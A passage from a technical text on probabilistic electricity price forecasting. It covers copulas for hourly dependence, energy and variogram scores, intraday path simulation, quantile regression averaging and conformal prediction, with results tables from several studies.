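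Rescaling accounts for the timing of extremes only to the extent that the standard deviation, s, is predictable. If the first spike comes on a day when s is low, the Pareto tail gives it more probability than a normal distribution would, but the 90% interval is still narrow. Estimating the spike probability from tomorrow's residual load or reserve margin can raise the upper bound before that first spike.

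## Simulating whole price paths

A battery's profit depends on the price spread, the difference between its selling and buying prices. Separate intervals for the hours when it buys and sells don't show how the two prices move together. A model can therefore give the right spike probability for every hour and still give the wrong risk for the battery's profit.

Suppose the forecast errors for 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. are normal, each with a standard deviation of 20 GBP/MWh, and have a correlation of 0.7 because a windless day raises both prices. The variance of the price spread is

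20² + 20² − 2 × 0.7 × 20 × 20 = 240,

so its standard deviation is 15.5 GBP/MWh. If the errors were independent, the last term would be zero and the standard deviation would be 28.3. A forecaster who assumes independence would therefore extend the 90% interval for the price spread by 46.5 GBP/MWh to each side instead of 25.5, and it would contain 99.7% of outcomes.

This error can lead an operator to turn down a good trade. If the expected price spread is 40 GBP/MWh and the battery's costs are 20, the trade has a 9.8% probability of losing money, but a forecaster who assumes independence would estimate 24%. Assuming independence can also make a battery look too valuable. If the operator can wait and sell in the more expensive of two hours with the same expected price, that choice is worth 6.2 GBP/MWh on average, but the forecaster would estimate 11.3.

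For a retailer who has to buy one megawatt-hour in each hour, assuming that hourly prices are independent has the opposite effect and makes the interval too narrow. The standard deviation of the total cost is 36.9 GBP, compared with 28.3 GBP under independence, so a nominal 90% interval that assumes independence covers only 79% of outcomes.

### Keeping the hours together

The simplest remedy is to add all 24 errors from the same past day to tomorrow's point forecasts, as Weron and Maciejowska did in their historical simulation. If prices were above the forecast all evening on that day, the simulated path will also be above tomorrow's forecast all evening.

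But 182 past days contain only 182 patterns of errors, and the hourly distributions have to come from those same errors. If the forecaster wants to take the hourly distributions from another model, a copula can link them. A copula is the joint distribution of several variables after each has been converted to its probability level within its own distribution. If F₁ to F₂₄ are the distribution functions for the 24 hours, the joint distribution function is

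F(x₁, …, x₂₄) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F₂₄(x₂₄)),

where C is the copula. The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, use it in one of their benchmark methods. For day-ahead prices, the steps would be:

1. For each past day and hour, calculate the PIT value, the forecast probability of a price at or below the one that occurred.
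2. Convert it to the standard normal value with the same probability level. A PIT value of 0.95 becomes 1.645.
3. Estimate the correlations between the hours from these normal values.
4. Draw 24 new normal values with the same correlations.
5. Convert each one back to a probability level, and read off the price at that level in tomorrow's distribution for the hour.

If the draw is 1.2 for 5 p.m. and 0.5 for 6 p.m., the probability levels are 88.5% and 69.1%, and the simulated path goes through those quantiles for the two hours. The copula affects only the dependence between hours, so the interval for each hour stays the same.

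The Gaussian copula links extreme errors more weakly than ordinary ones. With a correlation of 0.7 between two hours, if one hour's price is above its 95% quantile, the other hour's price has a 39% chance of being above its own. For the 99.9% quantile, the chance is only 16%, and it falls towards zero at higher quantiles. Extreme prices often last for several hours during a shortage, so this copula can understate the cost of an evening shortage. A Student t copula links extreme prices more strongly.

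### The energy score

The CRPS judges one price at a time. The energy score extends it to whole paths. If X and X′ are two independent simulated paths and y is the path that occurred, then

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared price differences over all periods. With only one period, this is the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper.

However, the energy score penalises wrong dependence only weakly, as Chen and colleagues also note from earlier studies. In the battery example, a forecast with the correct correlation of 0.7 has an expected energy score of 17.1. Assuming independence overstates the standard deviation of the price spread by 83% but raises the score by only 2%, to 17.4. Making both hourly distributions about 30% too wide would raise the score by the same amount.

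Narajewski and Ziel (2020), in *Ensemble Forecasting for Intraday Electricity Prices*, took simulated paths of 31 prices and made the prices independent of one another while keeping the distribution of each. The energy score rose 6%, from 15.96 to 16.93, while the CRPS and the interval coverage did not change.

The variogram score is more sensitive to dependence. For every pair of periods i and j, it compares the realised price difference with the average difference on the simulated paths, and adds up the squares:

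VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where p is usually 0.5 or 1. In the same experiment it rose by 53%. Price differences are what matter to a battery, but the variogram score can't replace the energy score, because adding 100 EUR/MWh to every price on every simulated path would leave it unchanged.

### Simulating the last hours of intraday trading

Narajewski and Ziel simulated prices on the German continuous intraday market. For each hourly delivery period, they calculated the average price of all trades in every five-minute interval, weighted by volume. The forecast starts 185 minutes before delivery and ends 30 minutes before delivery, which gives 31 steps. At each step, the simulation does the following:

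1. Calculate the probability that a trade takes place in the next five minutes, and draw whether one does. If not, the price stays the same.
2. If a trade takes place, draw a price change from a distribution that depends on current market conditions.
3. Add the change to the path, and update the conditions for the next step.

The simulated price is P(t) = P(t−1) + α(t)ΔP(t), where α(t) is 1 if there is a trade and 0 otherwise. A large simulated change raises the volatility of the next few changes on that path, so some paths become more volatile than others.

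The price changes come from a Student t distribution whose centre depends on the last three price changes. Its standard deviation depends on the size of recent changes, the weekday, forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, the latest price and the time left before delivery. A logistic regression with similar inputs gives the probability of a trade.

The data run from July 2015 to October 2019. For each of 1,173 test days, Narajewski and Ziel fitted the models to the previous 365 days and simulated 1,000 paths for every delivery hour. The simplest benchmark draws a whole path of price changes from a random past day and adds it to the latest price. These are some of the results (their CRPS leaves out the factor of 2):

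| Model | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 99% interval | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past paths | 49.0% | 89.2% | 98.4% | 1.179 | 16.43 |
| Random walk with normal changes | 80.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 1.400 | 18.90 |
| Quantile regression with Gaussian copula | 55.9% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 1.186 | 16.54 |
| Student t, constant volatility | 71.2% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 1.255 | 17.28 |
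| Student t, changing volatility | 54.8% | 92.8% | 99.3% | 1.144 | 15.96 |

Letting the volatility change made the largest difference. With constant volatility, the heavy tails of the five-minute changes partly average out over 31 steps, so every session has a similar range of simulated prices. That range is too wide for most sessions and too narrow for a few. Drawing whole past paths avoids this problem because a turbulent session stays turbulent throughout.

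The best model improved on past paths by about 3% in both scores. The gain was much larger in the tails, where the pinball loss was 25% to 30% lower, but past paths had better coverage at the 50% and 90% levels.

In their 2022 study, Hirsch and Ziel let all four parameters of the price-change distribution depend on market conditions. They tried Johnson's SU distribution and a skewed Student t distribution. New inputs included updated wind and solar forecasts, power plant outages and the steepness of the supply curve in the day-ahead auction. If D is the demand implied by the latest intraday price and S(D) is the price on the supply curve at that demand, the steepness is

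(S(D + q) − S(D − q))/(2q),

with q between 500 and 2,000 MWh. It measures how much the price would move if supply changed by one megawatt-hour.

Only the latest price change helped predict the centre of the distribution, and only for some delivery hours. This would be expected if traders act immediately on new wind forecasts and outages. The size of price changes was more predictable. Volatility was higher close to delivery, when the supply curve was steep, and after cross-border trading closed an hour before delivery. None of the inputs predicted skewness.

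The test covered about 1,250 days up to July 2020, again with 365 days of fitting data and 1,000 paths:

| Model | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 99% interval | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past paths | 49.1% | 89.2% | 98.4% | 1.222 | 17.27 |
| ARIMA, fitted to the same session | 40.7% | 71.3% | 84.5% | 1.313 | 18.62 |
| Johnson's SU | 62.8% | 94.7% | 99.1% | 1.218 | 17.13 |
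| Skewed Student t | 60.4% | 93.6% | 98.9% | 1.748 | 28.25 |

Johnson's SU had a significantly better energy score than past paths, but only by 0.8%, and its 50% and 90% intervals were clearly too wide. The extra inputs explained what drives volatility but did not improve the calibration of the intervals. ARIMA, a linear time series model, used only prices from earlier in the same trading session. Its intervals were much too narrow, probably because volatility rises towards the end of a session.

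The skewed Student t model failed because of one event. On 11 March 2020, some price changes for one delivery hour exceeded 2,000 EUR/MWh, and the model's forecasts for that hour then became erratic. This raised the root mean squared error of its average path over the whole test to 109.7 EUR/MWh, compared with 6.6 for Johnson's SU, although the failure is not visible in its interval coverage.

### Simulating all delivery hours together

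These simulations treat each delivery hour separately, so they can't show the risk of buying power for one hour and selling it for another. *Multivariate Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2023) simulates all 24 delivery hours together. Each path starts at the day-ahead price when intraday trading opens and moves in 15-minute steps. Price changes follow Johnson's SU distribution, and a Gaussian copula links simultaneous changes across delivery hours.

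They tested the models on 2022, during the energy crisis, and refitted them every month to the latest two years of data. The table shows energy scores with and without links between the delivery hours:

| Method | All trading, independent | All trading, linked | Last three hours, independent | Last three hours, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past paths | 812.7 | 801.9 | 191.4 | 185.9 |
| Johnson's SU | 1,028.4 | 992.1 | 258.1 | 243.1 |

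Linking the hours improved the energy score by 1.3% to 5.8%. Because this score is so insensitive to dependence, forecasts of price spreads may have improved by much more. Letting the dependence change during the session did not help further.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dependence. Adding the copula to the Johnson's SU model worsened the CRPS from 6.36 to 7.46. A copula alone should leave the CRPS unchanged, so the hourly distributions must have changed too, possibly because Hirsch and Ziel estimated covariances between the transformed price changes instead of correlations. Using covariances changes the width of the hourly distributions if the transformed values don't have a variance of exactly 1.

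Drawing whole past days gave the best energy score, 19% better than Johnson's SU with the copula. The predictive distributions from that more complicated model had become too narrow during the crisis. Drawing past days also can't produce absurd prices, because every simulated change really happened.

### Paths from a neural network

A neural network can also produce whole paths without separate hourly distributions and a copula. Chen and colleagues' network takes market data and 100 random numbers as inputs and outputs ten prices, covering three hours to 30 minutes before delivery. New random numbers give a new path. Training minimises the energy score. To reduce the effect of random starting values, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks and drew 1,000 paths from each, for a total of 10,000 paths per forecast.

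The networks were trained once, on 630 days of German data, and tested on 200 days from March to September 2019. One benchmark used quantile regression with a Gaussian copula, and the other added whole error paths from the previous 240 days to a point forecast. The networks' statistical scores were competitive with those of the benchmarks, and their paths led to higher profits for a producer choosing when to sell one megawatt-hour for each delivery hour.

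Training with the energy score is a possible weakness, because the score may worsen only slightly when a network gets the dependence between prices quite wrong. The network's price spreads are therefore worth checking separately. The test also ended before the pandemic and the energy crisis, so it doesn't show how a network trained only once would perform after a sudden change in the market.

### Paths from errors in wind, solar and demand forecasts

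*Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* compares three ways to build an ensemble of price paths. Its price model is a support vector regression, which predicts prices from similar past situations. The first method takes the latest known errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts for a past session and calculates how they changed over the following hours. It then applies the same changes to today's inputs and reruns the price model. The second, a form of historical simulation, adds the price model's past error paths to today's forecast. The third uses past price changes without a price model.

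The test covered quarter-hourly delivery periods in Germany in 2020, with prices in five-minute steps:

| Source of the paths | Mean absolute error of median path (EUR/MWh) | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts | 4.938 | 2.247 |
| Price model's past errors | 4.955 | 2.049 |
| Past price changes | 4.982 | 1.947 |

The method with the best median path had the worst CRPS. Its median was only 0.3% more accurate than historical simulation's, but its CRPS was 9.7% worse. Changing the demand, wind and solar inputs barely changed the model's output, so the simulated paths were too close together. The paths also left out other causes of price changes, such as a shortage of buyers or sellers.

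Historical simulation may have done worse than past price changes because it used in-sample errors, which tend to be too small. The study also tested keeping only the past sessions with the largest weights in the regression, on average 88 out of 456, which improved the CRPS of historical simulation to 1.993. A support vector regression gives the largest weights to observations it fits poorly, so the selection probably favoured large errors and widened the ensemble.

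A trader who profits from price differences usually earned more using paths built from demand, wind and solar errors than using historical simulation, but with a higher risk of losses. The trading test ignored transaction costs. Profits generally rose when the trader updated the ensemble during the session by giving more weight to paths close to the prices observed so far. The median gain was about 2.5% for this trader and 4% for a seller. Updating the weights doesn't require running the price model again.

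### Hourly intervals and simultaneous bands

If each hourly interval has a 90% chance of containing its price, the chance that all 24 of a day's prices fall inside their intervals is lower. It is 8% if the 24 errors are independent, and about 49% if they are normal with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of hours. A simultaneous band is a set of hourly ranges that together contain the whole price path with a stated probability.

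Chen and colleagues build an upper band, which the whole path should stay below, as follows:

1. Find the highest price on each simulated path.
2. Discard the paths with the highest maxima until the stated share, such as 95%, remains.
3. At each time, take the highest price among the remaining paths.

The lower band uses the lowest prices in the same way. Every discarded path has at least one price higher than every price on the remaining paths, so exactly 95% of the simulated paths stay below the upper band. A new path is slightly less likely to stay below it, because the band follows the edge of a limited number of paths. Together, a 95% upper band and a 95% lower band contain at least 90% of the simulated paths.

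A cautious seller can choose the time when the lower band is highest, and a more adventurous one the time when the upper band is highest. But the method is less suitable for a full day of prices. Few paths have their maximum at 3 a.m., so the procedure would rarely discard a path for an unusually high price at that hour. Measuring each price relative to the usual variation in its own hour solves this:

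1. For each hour, calculate the median m and the standard deviation s of the simulated prices.
2. For each path, find the largest value of |price − m|/s over the day.
3. Find the number d that 90% of these values do not exceed.
4. Set the band for each hour from m − ds to m + ds.

With 24 normal errors and a correlation of 0.7, d is about 2.5. If the standard deviation is 20 GBP/MWh, the band extends about 50 GBP/MWh on each side of the median, compared with 33 for the hourly intervals. For skewed prices, the forecaster can use separate values of s above and below the median.

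A simultaneous band is useful when a single extreme price can cause trouble, for example by exhausting a trader's cash reserve. It is unnecessarily wide for a purchase in one particular hour, and it doesn't give the risk to a battery's total profit.

To test a band, the forecaster records a hit for each day when all 24 prices are inside it and a miss otherwise, then applies Kupiec's test to the daily results. Correlation between hours of the same day then no longer distorts the test.

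## Quantile regression and conformal correction

When simulated intervals fail coverage tests, a forecaster has two main alternatives to trusting the simulated distribution. Quantile regression estimates each bound directly from past forecasts and prices. Conformal prediction moves the bounds by an amount calculated from held-out errors. The forecaster can also apply either method to a simulation's output.

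### Quantile regression averaging

Ordinary regression estimates the expected price by minimising squared errors. Quantile regression estimates a chosen quantile by minimising pinball loss instead. In quantile regression averaging (QRA), the inputs are point forecasts p₁ to pₘ from several models:

Q(τ) = b₀ + b₁p₁ + … + bₘpₘ.

The forecaster uses past days to estimate separate coefficients for each quantile level τ. Suppose two models forecast prices p₁ and p₂, and the estimated 5% and 95% quantiles are −6 + 0.5p₁ + 0.4p₂ and 4 + 0.3p₁ + 0.9p₂. If the forecasts are 90 and 110 GBP/MWh, the 90% interval runs from 83 to 130. If the second forecast rises to 160, the interval shifts up and widens, running from 103 to 175. To correct a simulation, the forecaster can use the simulation's median and 95% quantile as the inputs.

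Combining point forecasts in this way avoids a problem with combining intervals. The average of several models' 90% intervals does not in general have 90% coverage, even if each of them does.

Nowotarski and Weron introduced quantile regression averaging (QRA) in their PJM study, using point forecasts from twelve models. QRA's 50% and 90% intervals covered 53.6% and 92.1% of prices, compared with 56.5% and 94.2% for the best single model. The 90% intervals had an average width of 21.1 USD/MWh for QRA and 20.7 USD/MWh for the single model. Averaging the twelve forecasts first and then adding quantiles of past errors worked less well, with 94.4% coverage and an average width of 25.7 USD/MWh. Those intervals contained every price in the late morning and early afternoon.

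QRA passed Kupiec's test at the 1% level in 20 of the 24 hours. This is weak evidence of good calibration, because with only 114 test days a 90% interval passes if its coverage is within about 7 percentage points of 90%.

QRA becomes unreliable when it has many similar forecasts as inputs, since the regression can't tell which of them deserves the weight. Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, therefore condensed the forecasts of 32 models into a single factor, the weighted combination that captures most of their common movement. They tested it on British half-hourly prices for 2012, with a linear model and a QRA of five forecasts for comparison:

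| Method | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Average width of 90% interval (GBP/MWh) | Interval score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, normal errors | 44.4% | 83.8% | 16.0 | 27.7 |
| QRA | 45.7% | 85.1% | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| Factor QRA | 46.7% | 86.8% | 16.9 | 25.1 |

All three methods covered too few prices, probably because prices were more volatile in 2012 than in the period before. Factor QRA came closest to nominal coverage, but its 90% intervals passed Kupiec's test at the 5% level in only 27 of the 48 half-hours. Its interval score was about 1% better than QRA's, but at the 50% level QRA scored better.

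A drawback of using one factor is that, when the 32 forecasts are highly correlated, the factor is close to their average, so the interval depends on their general level but hardly on how much they disagree. Maciejowska and colleagues chose one factor because it gave the best intervals in a preliminary analysis. Other variants keep the forecasts separate. One adds a lasso penalty, which sets the weights of redundant forecasts to zero, and another smooths the pinball loss.

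### When quantiles cross

Because QRA fits each quantile separately, the estimated 90% quantile can be higher than the 95% quantile. For example, in a regression on a single point forecast p, the 90% quantile might be 5 + 1.10p and the 95% quantile 15 + 1.02p. These lines cross at a forecast of 125 GBP/MWh. At a forecast of 150, the 90% quantile is 170 and the 95% quantile is 168, which is impossible for a real distribution. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, often at unusually high or low forecasts, where there are few past prices to fit.

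The usual fix is to sort the estimates, so that 168 becomes the 90% quantile and 170 the 95% quantile. Sorting never increases the total pinball loss. Swapping these two numbers reduces it by the difference in quantile level times the difference between the estimates, 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, whatever the actual price. A forecaster could instead impose the correct order during fitting, but this takes more computation and does not guarantee the order for every possible input.

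Sorting doesn't make the quantiles accurate, however. If the upper quantiles cross at a forecast of 150, the data probably provide little information about either of them at that price level.

### The split conformal algorithm

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on days that the model has not seen. In its simplest form, called split conformal prediction, the forecaster takes these steps for an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α:

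1. Divide the past days into a training set and a calibration set of n days.
2. Fit any price model to the training set.
3. Predict the calibration days and record the absolute errors.
4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Forecast tomorrow's price with the same model, then add and subtract that error.

Suppose there are nine calibration days with errors of −22, −14, −9, −5, −2, 3, 8, 17 and 41 GBP/MWh. For an 80% interval, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest absolute error is 22. If the forecast for tomorrow is 80, the interval is 58 to 102. A 90% interval uses the largest absolute error and runs from 39 to 121. For a 95% interval, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinitely wide. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration days.

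The algorithm guarantees that

1 − α ≤ P(price inside the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two errors are exactly equal. The proof resembles the earlier argument about gaps between simulated prices. If tomorrow is no different from the calibration days, its absolute error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), which is exactly 80% in the example. The guarantee holds for any sample size, any error distribution and any model. A bad model gives wide intervals, but their coverage is still correct.

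The ranks are equally likely if the days are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration days and tomorrow would not change their joint distribution. Independent days from the same distribution are exchangeable, but electricity prices usually are not. If the gas price doubled last week, tomorrow's error is likely to be larger than most of the errors from the spring.

Kath and Ziel (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*, assign past days to the training and calibration sets at random, partly so that the training set doesn't miss a whole season. But a random split can't make tomorrow exchangeable with the past. As with repeated splits, the calibration errors also don't reflect market changes between fitting and forecasting. Kath and Ziel advise against the method for series with strong structural breaks.

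### Signed errors and historical simulation

Absolute errors always give a symmetric interval, which suits skewed prices badly. In the example, the 80% interval extends 22 GBP/MWh either side of the forecast, which reaches the most negative error but excludes an upward error of 41. The forecaster can instead keep the signs of the errors and apply the same ranking rule to each tail. With 10% of the probability in each tail, the most negative and most positive errors set the limits, giving an interval of 58 to 121 GBP/MWh.

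Conformal prediction is almost the same as historical simulation, which adds past out-of-sample errors to the forecast and takes quantiles of the results, but the two methods select slightly different errors. For a 95% interval from 182 errors, historical simulation uses roughly the fifth smallest and fifth largest, which gives an expected coverage of 94.5% if the errors are exchangeable. Conformal prediction uses the fourth smallest and fourth largest, which raises the expected coverage to 95.6%.

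Split conformal prediction takes all its errors from one fitted model, as the proof requires. Historical simulation refits the model every day, so the simple proof doesn't apply directly, but its errors reflect how far the market tends to move between fitting and forecasting. For electricity prices, this may be more useful than a guarantee whose main condition doesn't hold.

### Scaling by local volatility

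Normalised conformal prediction rescales errors much as filtered historical simulation does. A second model predicts the size of the error, ê, from variables known in advance. Each calibration score is |y − p|/ê, where y is the price and p the point forecast. The interval is p ± λê, where λ is the k-th smallest score.

The second model often underestimates errors because it learns from the errors on the training set. This makes the calibration scores larger, which raises λ and preserves average coverage. But if ê is close to zero on some calibration days, a few very large scores can make every interval too wide.

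Kath and Ziel tested this version on Nord Pool day-ahead prices over 182 days in 2013. They used three price models: a lasso regression, a nearest-neighbour method that averages similar past days, and a support vector regression. For comparison, they added quantiles of each model's absolute in-sample errors. These are the results for nominal 90% intervals:

| Method | Coverage | Hours passing Kupiec's test (of 24) | Average width (EUR/MWh) | Interval score |
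|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, conformal | 89.5% | 23 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Lasso, in-sample errors | 93.1% | 16 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, conformal | 90.0% | 19 | 7.7 | 11.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, in-sample errors | 95.9% | 9 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| Support vectors, conformal | 90.3% | 23 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Support vectors, in-sample errors | 93.3% | 16 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| QRA of the three models | 80.9% | 4 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

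Conformal intervals covered between 89.5% and 90.3% of prices, compared with 80.9% for QRA, but were 8% to 24% wider. QRA still had a better interval score than two of the three conformal methods. Prices fell outside its intervals almost twice as often as they should have, but they must have done so by fairly small amounts.

The comparison also put QRA at a disadvantage, because Kath and Ziel fitted its regressions to only eight weeks of data, or 56 prices for each hour. With three weights, the fitted 5% quantile exactly matches three of those prices and lies above at most two others, so the bound depends on very few days. They report that more hours passed in an earlier Nord Pool study of QRA, which used other point forecasts.

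On the prices from the 2014 forecasting competition, QRA and the best conformal method had similar coverage (87.4% and 87.7%), but QRA had the better interval score (48.6 against 52.0). On the German intraday market, conformal intervals covered 89.4% to 90.2% of prices and QRA covered 83.3%. However, intervals based on in-sample errors already covered 89.4% to 90.8% there, and conformal prediction improved the interval score only for the lasso regression, by less than 1%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the coverage of conformal intervals than for their overall quality.

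Kath and Ziel also tried replacing outlier prices before fitting. This made the forecasts 5% to 10% worse, so they kept the outliers.

### Correcting estimated quantiles

Conformal prediction can start from a complete interval instead of a point forecast. In *On-line conformalized neural networks ensembles for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices*, Brusaferri, Ballarino and colleagues (2024) correct each bound separately. If L and U are the estimated bounds of a 90% interval and y is the actual price, the forecaster calculates L − y and y − U for every calibration day. Each difference is positive when the price falls outside that bound and negative when it falls inside. The 95% quantile of each set of differences, again calculated with n + 1 in the ranking rule, is how far to move that bound outwards.

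Suppose a simulation gives an interval of 60 to 130 GBP/MWh for tomorrow, and there are 182 calibration days. For each bound, the forecaster takes the 174th smallest calibration score. If this is 12 for the upper bound, that bound rises to 142. If it is −4 for the lower bound, that bound moves inwards to 64. The two bounds can need different corrections, as they do here. The corrected interval keeps the simulation's information about which days are risky.

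A fixed shift of 12 GBP/MWh may be too much on a windy night and too little on an evening when supply is tight. The forecaster can instead correct the probability level. To do this, the forecaster calculates each calibration day's PIT value, which is the share of simulated prices below the realised price. If the 174th smallest PIT value is 0.98, the new upper bound is the 98% quantile of tomorrow's ensemble. This correction moves the bound furthest on days when the simulated prices are widely spread. The method fails if the realised price is often above every simulated price, because no quantile of the ensemble is then high enough.

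### Updates for a changing market

The simplest way to adapt to a changing market is to use only recent calibration days and drop the oldest each day. A feedback rule reacts faster. Let c(t) be the correction that the forecaster adds to the upper bound on day t, and let m(t) be 1 if the price is above the corrected bound and 0 otherwise. For a 5% miss rate, the rule is

c(t+1) = c(t) + η(m(t) − 0.05),

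where η sets the size of the step. If η is 20 GBP/MWh, a miss raises the next day's bound by 19, and each day without a miss lowers it by 1.

Adding up the changes over T days gives

miss rate = 0.05 + (c(T) − c(0))/(ηT).

If the correction stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the long-run miss rate is 5%. This result doesn't require exchangeability. Legal price limits help to keep the correction in range. Prices can't exceed a bound above the cap, so the updates lower it. Over one year, the step size η still matters. If the correction has to rise by 40 GBP/MWh, the miss rate is 5.5% with an η of 20 and 16% with an η of 1. But a large η makes the bounds jump after every miss.

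Brusaferri and colleagues combine this rule with a further term that reacts to the accumulated surplus of misses. They applied it to ensembles of four neural networks, retrained every day, with 182 calibration days. The test covered Germany from mid-2019 to the end of 2020 and six Italian price zones from August 2018 to August 2019. The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals in four of these markets. The last three columns use the same networks, which estimate quantiles directly:

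| Market | Absolute errors | QRA | Uncorrected quantiles | Corrected | Corrected, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 79% | 78% | 75% | 78% | 80% |
| Northern Italy | 81% | 78% | 73% | 77% | 80% |
| Sardinia | 78% | 76% | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Sicily | 79% | 79% | 75% | 77% | 78% |

Under exchangeability, the corrected quantiles would have covered at least 80% on average. They fell 2 to 5 percentage points short, probably because the markets changed during the six months of calibration data. Feedback recovered 1 to 3 points. Brusaferri and colleagues used the same feedback settings in every market and suggest that tuning them separately for each market could give more stable results.

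Split conformal prediction with absolute errors came close to 80% coverage, but its intervals were the same width on easy and difficult days. In Germany its interval score was 20.3, compared with 17.7 for the uncorrected quantiles, 17.5 after correction and 17.4 with feedback. Most of the improvement therefore came from estimating quantiles that vary with conditions, while the corrections improved coverage without worsening the score.

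*Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) tests two other conformal methods for time series on Irish prices from 2019 to 2022. The first, ensemble batch prediction intervals (EnbPI), fits the price model to many resampled versions of the data and uses leave-one-out errors, so the forecaster doesn't have to set calibration days aside. The second, sequential predictive conformal inference (SPCI), uses a quantile random forest to predict the quantiles of the next error from recent errors, so the interval widens after large errors if such errors tend to follow one another.

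In the day-ahead market, 80% intervals from quantile regression covered fewer than 80% of prices with all four price models. The conformal methods consistently had better coverage. Their intervals were also wider for less accurate models, while the width of the quantile regression intervals had little to do with model accuracy.

Conformal prediction does less well on pinball loss. With gradient boosting, one of the two most accurate models, the loss was 3.62 for quantile regression, 3.76 for EnbPI and 3.71 for SPCI. Averaging the bounds from all three methods gave 3.48, the best result in the day-ahead comparison. With a linear model, SPCI reduced the loss from 8.35 to 4.08, but QRA did as poorly as plain quantile regression, so the linear quantile fits may have been faulty.

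O'Connor and colleagues report that the averaged intervals also increased a simulated battery's returns in the day-ahead and balancing markets. The averaged intervals have no coverage guarantee of their own, even though two of their three components are conformal. In a review of forecasting methods, O'Connor and colleagues describe conformal prediction as well established for day-ahead prices but still little used for balancing prices, and say it needs further work for extreme price swings.

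### Right on average, wrong in particular hours

Conformal correction guarantees only marginal coverage. If a forecaster pools the calibration errors of all 24 hours, the intervals will be too wide in quiet hours and too narrow in volatile evening hours, as in the earlier example of calm and volatile days. Calibrating each hour separately solves this particular problem.

The same thing happens with QRA. In the tests by Brusaferri and colleagues, its 80% intervals averaged 76% to 79% coverage in all seven markets, but coverage varied noticeably from hour to hour.

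Correct coverage in every hour of the day still allows misses to cluster in time. On the German intraday market, Kath and Ziel's conformal 90% intervals passed Kupiec's test in all 24 hours with each of the three price models. The lasso and support vector intervals passed Christoffersen's joint test, which also detects clustering, in only 14 hours, and the nearest-neighbour intervals passed it in none. Feedback has a similar limitation, because the bound rises only after a miss. The first spike of a windless spell can still fall outside the interval, and the wide intervals that follow bring average coverage back to its target.

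The conformal coverage guarantee is an average over the sets of errors the forecaster might have drawn, as is the expected coverage of a simulated interval. With 182 exchangeable errors in each set, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across sets.

No method can guarantee correct coverage for every combination of inputs from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. A forecaster can get the guarantee for a few broad groups, such as days with high and low forecast residual load, by calibrating each group separately. If only 18 of the 182 calibration days have high forecast residual load, that group has too few errors for a 90% interval that treats the two tails separately, which needs at least 19. An interval based on absolute errors has to use the largest of the 18, so a single price spike sets the width for every day in the group.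 The groups must also depend only on what the forecaster knows in advance, so calibration by group can't guarantee coverage in hours selected by their realised price. Agrawal and O'Sullivan examine coverage in such hours in their British comparison of conformal correction and model combination.

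## Coverage in spike hours and negative-price hours

About 5% of prices, or 438 hours a year, should fall above a nominal 90% interval. In 2025, the British day-ahead price exceeded 200 GBP/MWh in only 52 hours, so the interval could miss all of them and its marginal coverage could still be exactly 90%. Agrawal and O'Sullivan therefore also measured outcome-conditional coverage for hours with very high prices and for hours with negative prices.

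### Seven forecasts for Great Britain in 2025

The comparison centres on two models. The first is a quantile regression forest of 500 decision trees, fitted to the latest 364 days. The second is a recurrent neural network, which is trained on the latest 728 days. It processes the previous day's 24 prices in order, then the forecasts of demand, wind and solar output for the day ahead.

The other forecasts are the baseline of past prices at the same hour, a linear quantile regression, and LEAR-QRA, which applies QRA to three versions of a lasso regression on past prices. Two further forecasts use QRA to combine the network with the forest, with or without LEAR-QRA. These are the results for nominal 90% intervals over all 8,759 hours of 2025:

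| Forecast | Coverage, all hours | Average width (GBP/MWh) | Interval score | Coverage above 200 GBP/MWh (52 hours) | Coverage below zero (149 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices at the same hour | 86.4% | 92.7 | 147.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 8% | 72% |
| LEAR-QRA | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% | 48% |
| Forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% | 70% |
| Network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% | 87% |
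| QRA of network and forest | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% | 81% |
| QRA of all three | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% | 81% |

The network had a slightly better CRPS than the forest (5.59 against 5.85, not a significant difference), and its overall (marginal) coverage was closer to 90%. But its intervals contained only 6 of the 52 prices above 200 GBP/MWh, while the forest's contained 37. The network's 46 misses had little effect on its marginal coverage, which would have risen only from 89.5% to 90.0% if its intervals had contained those prices too.

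### Why the forest reached the spikes

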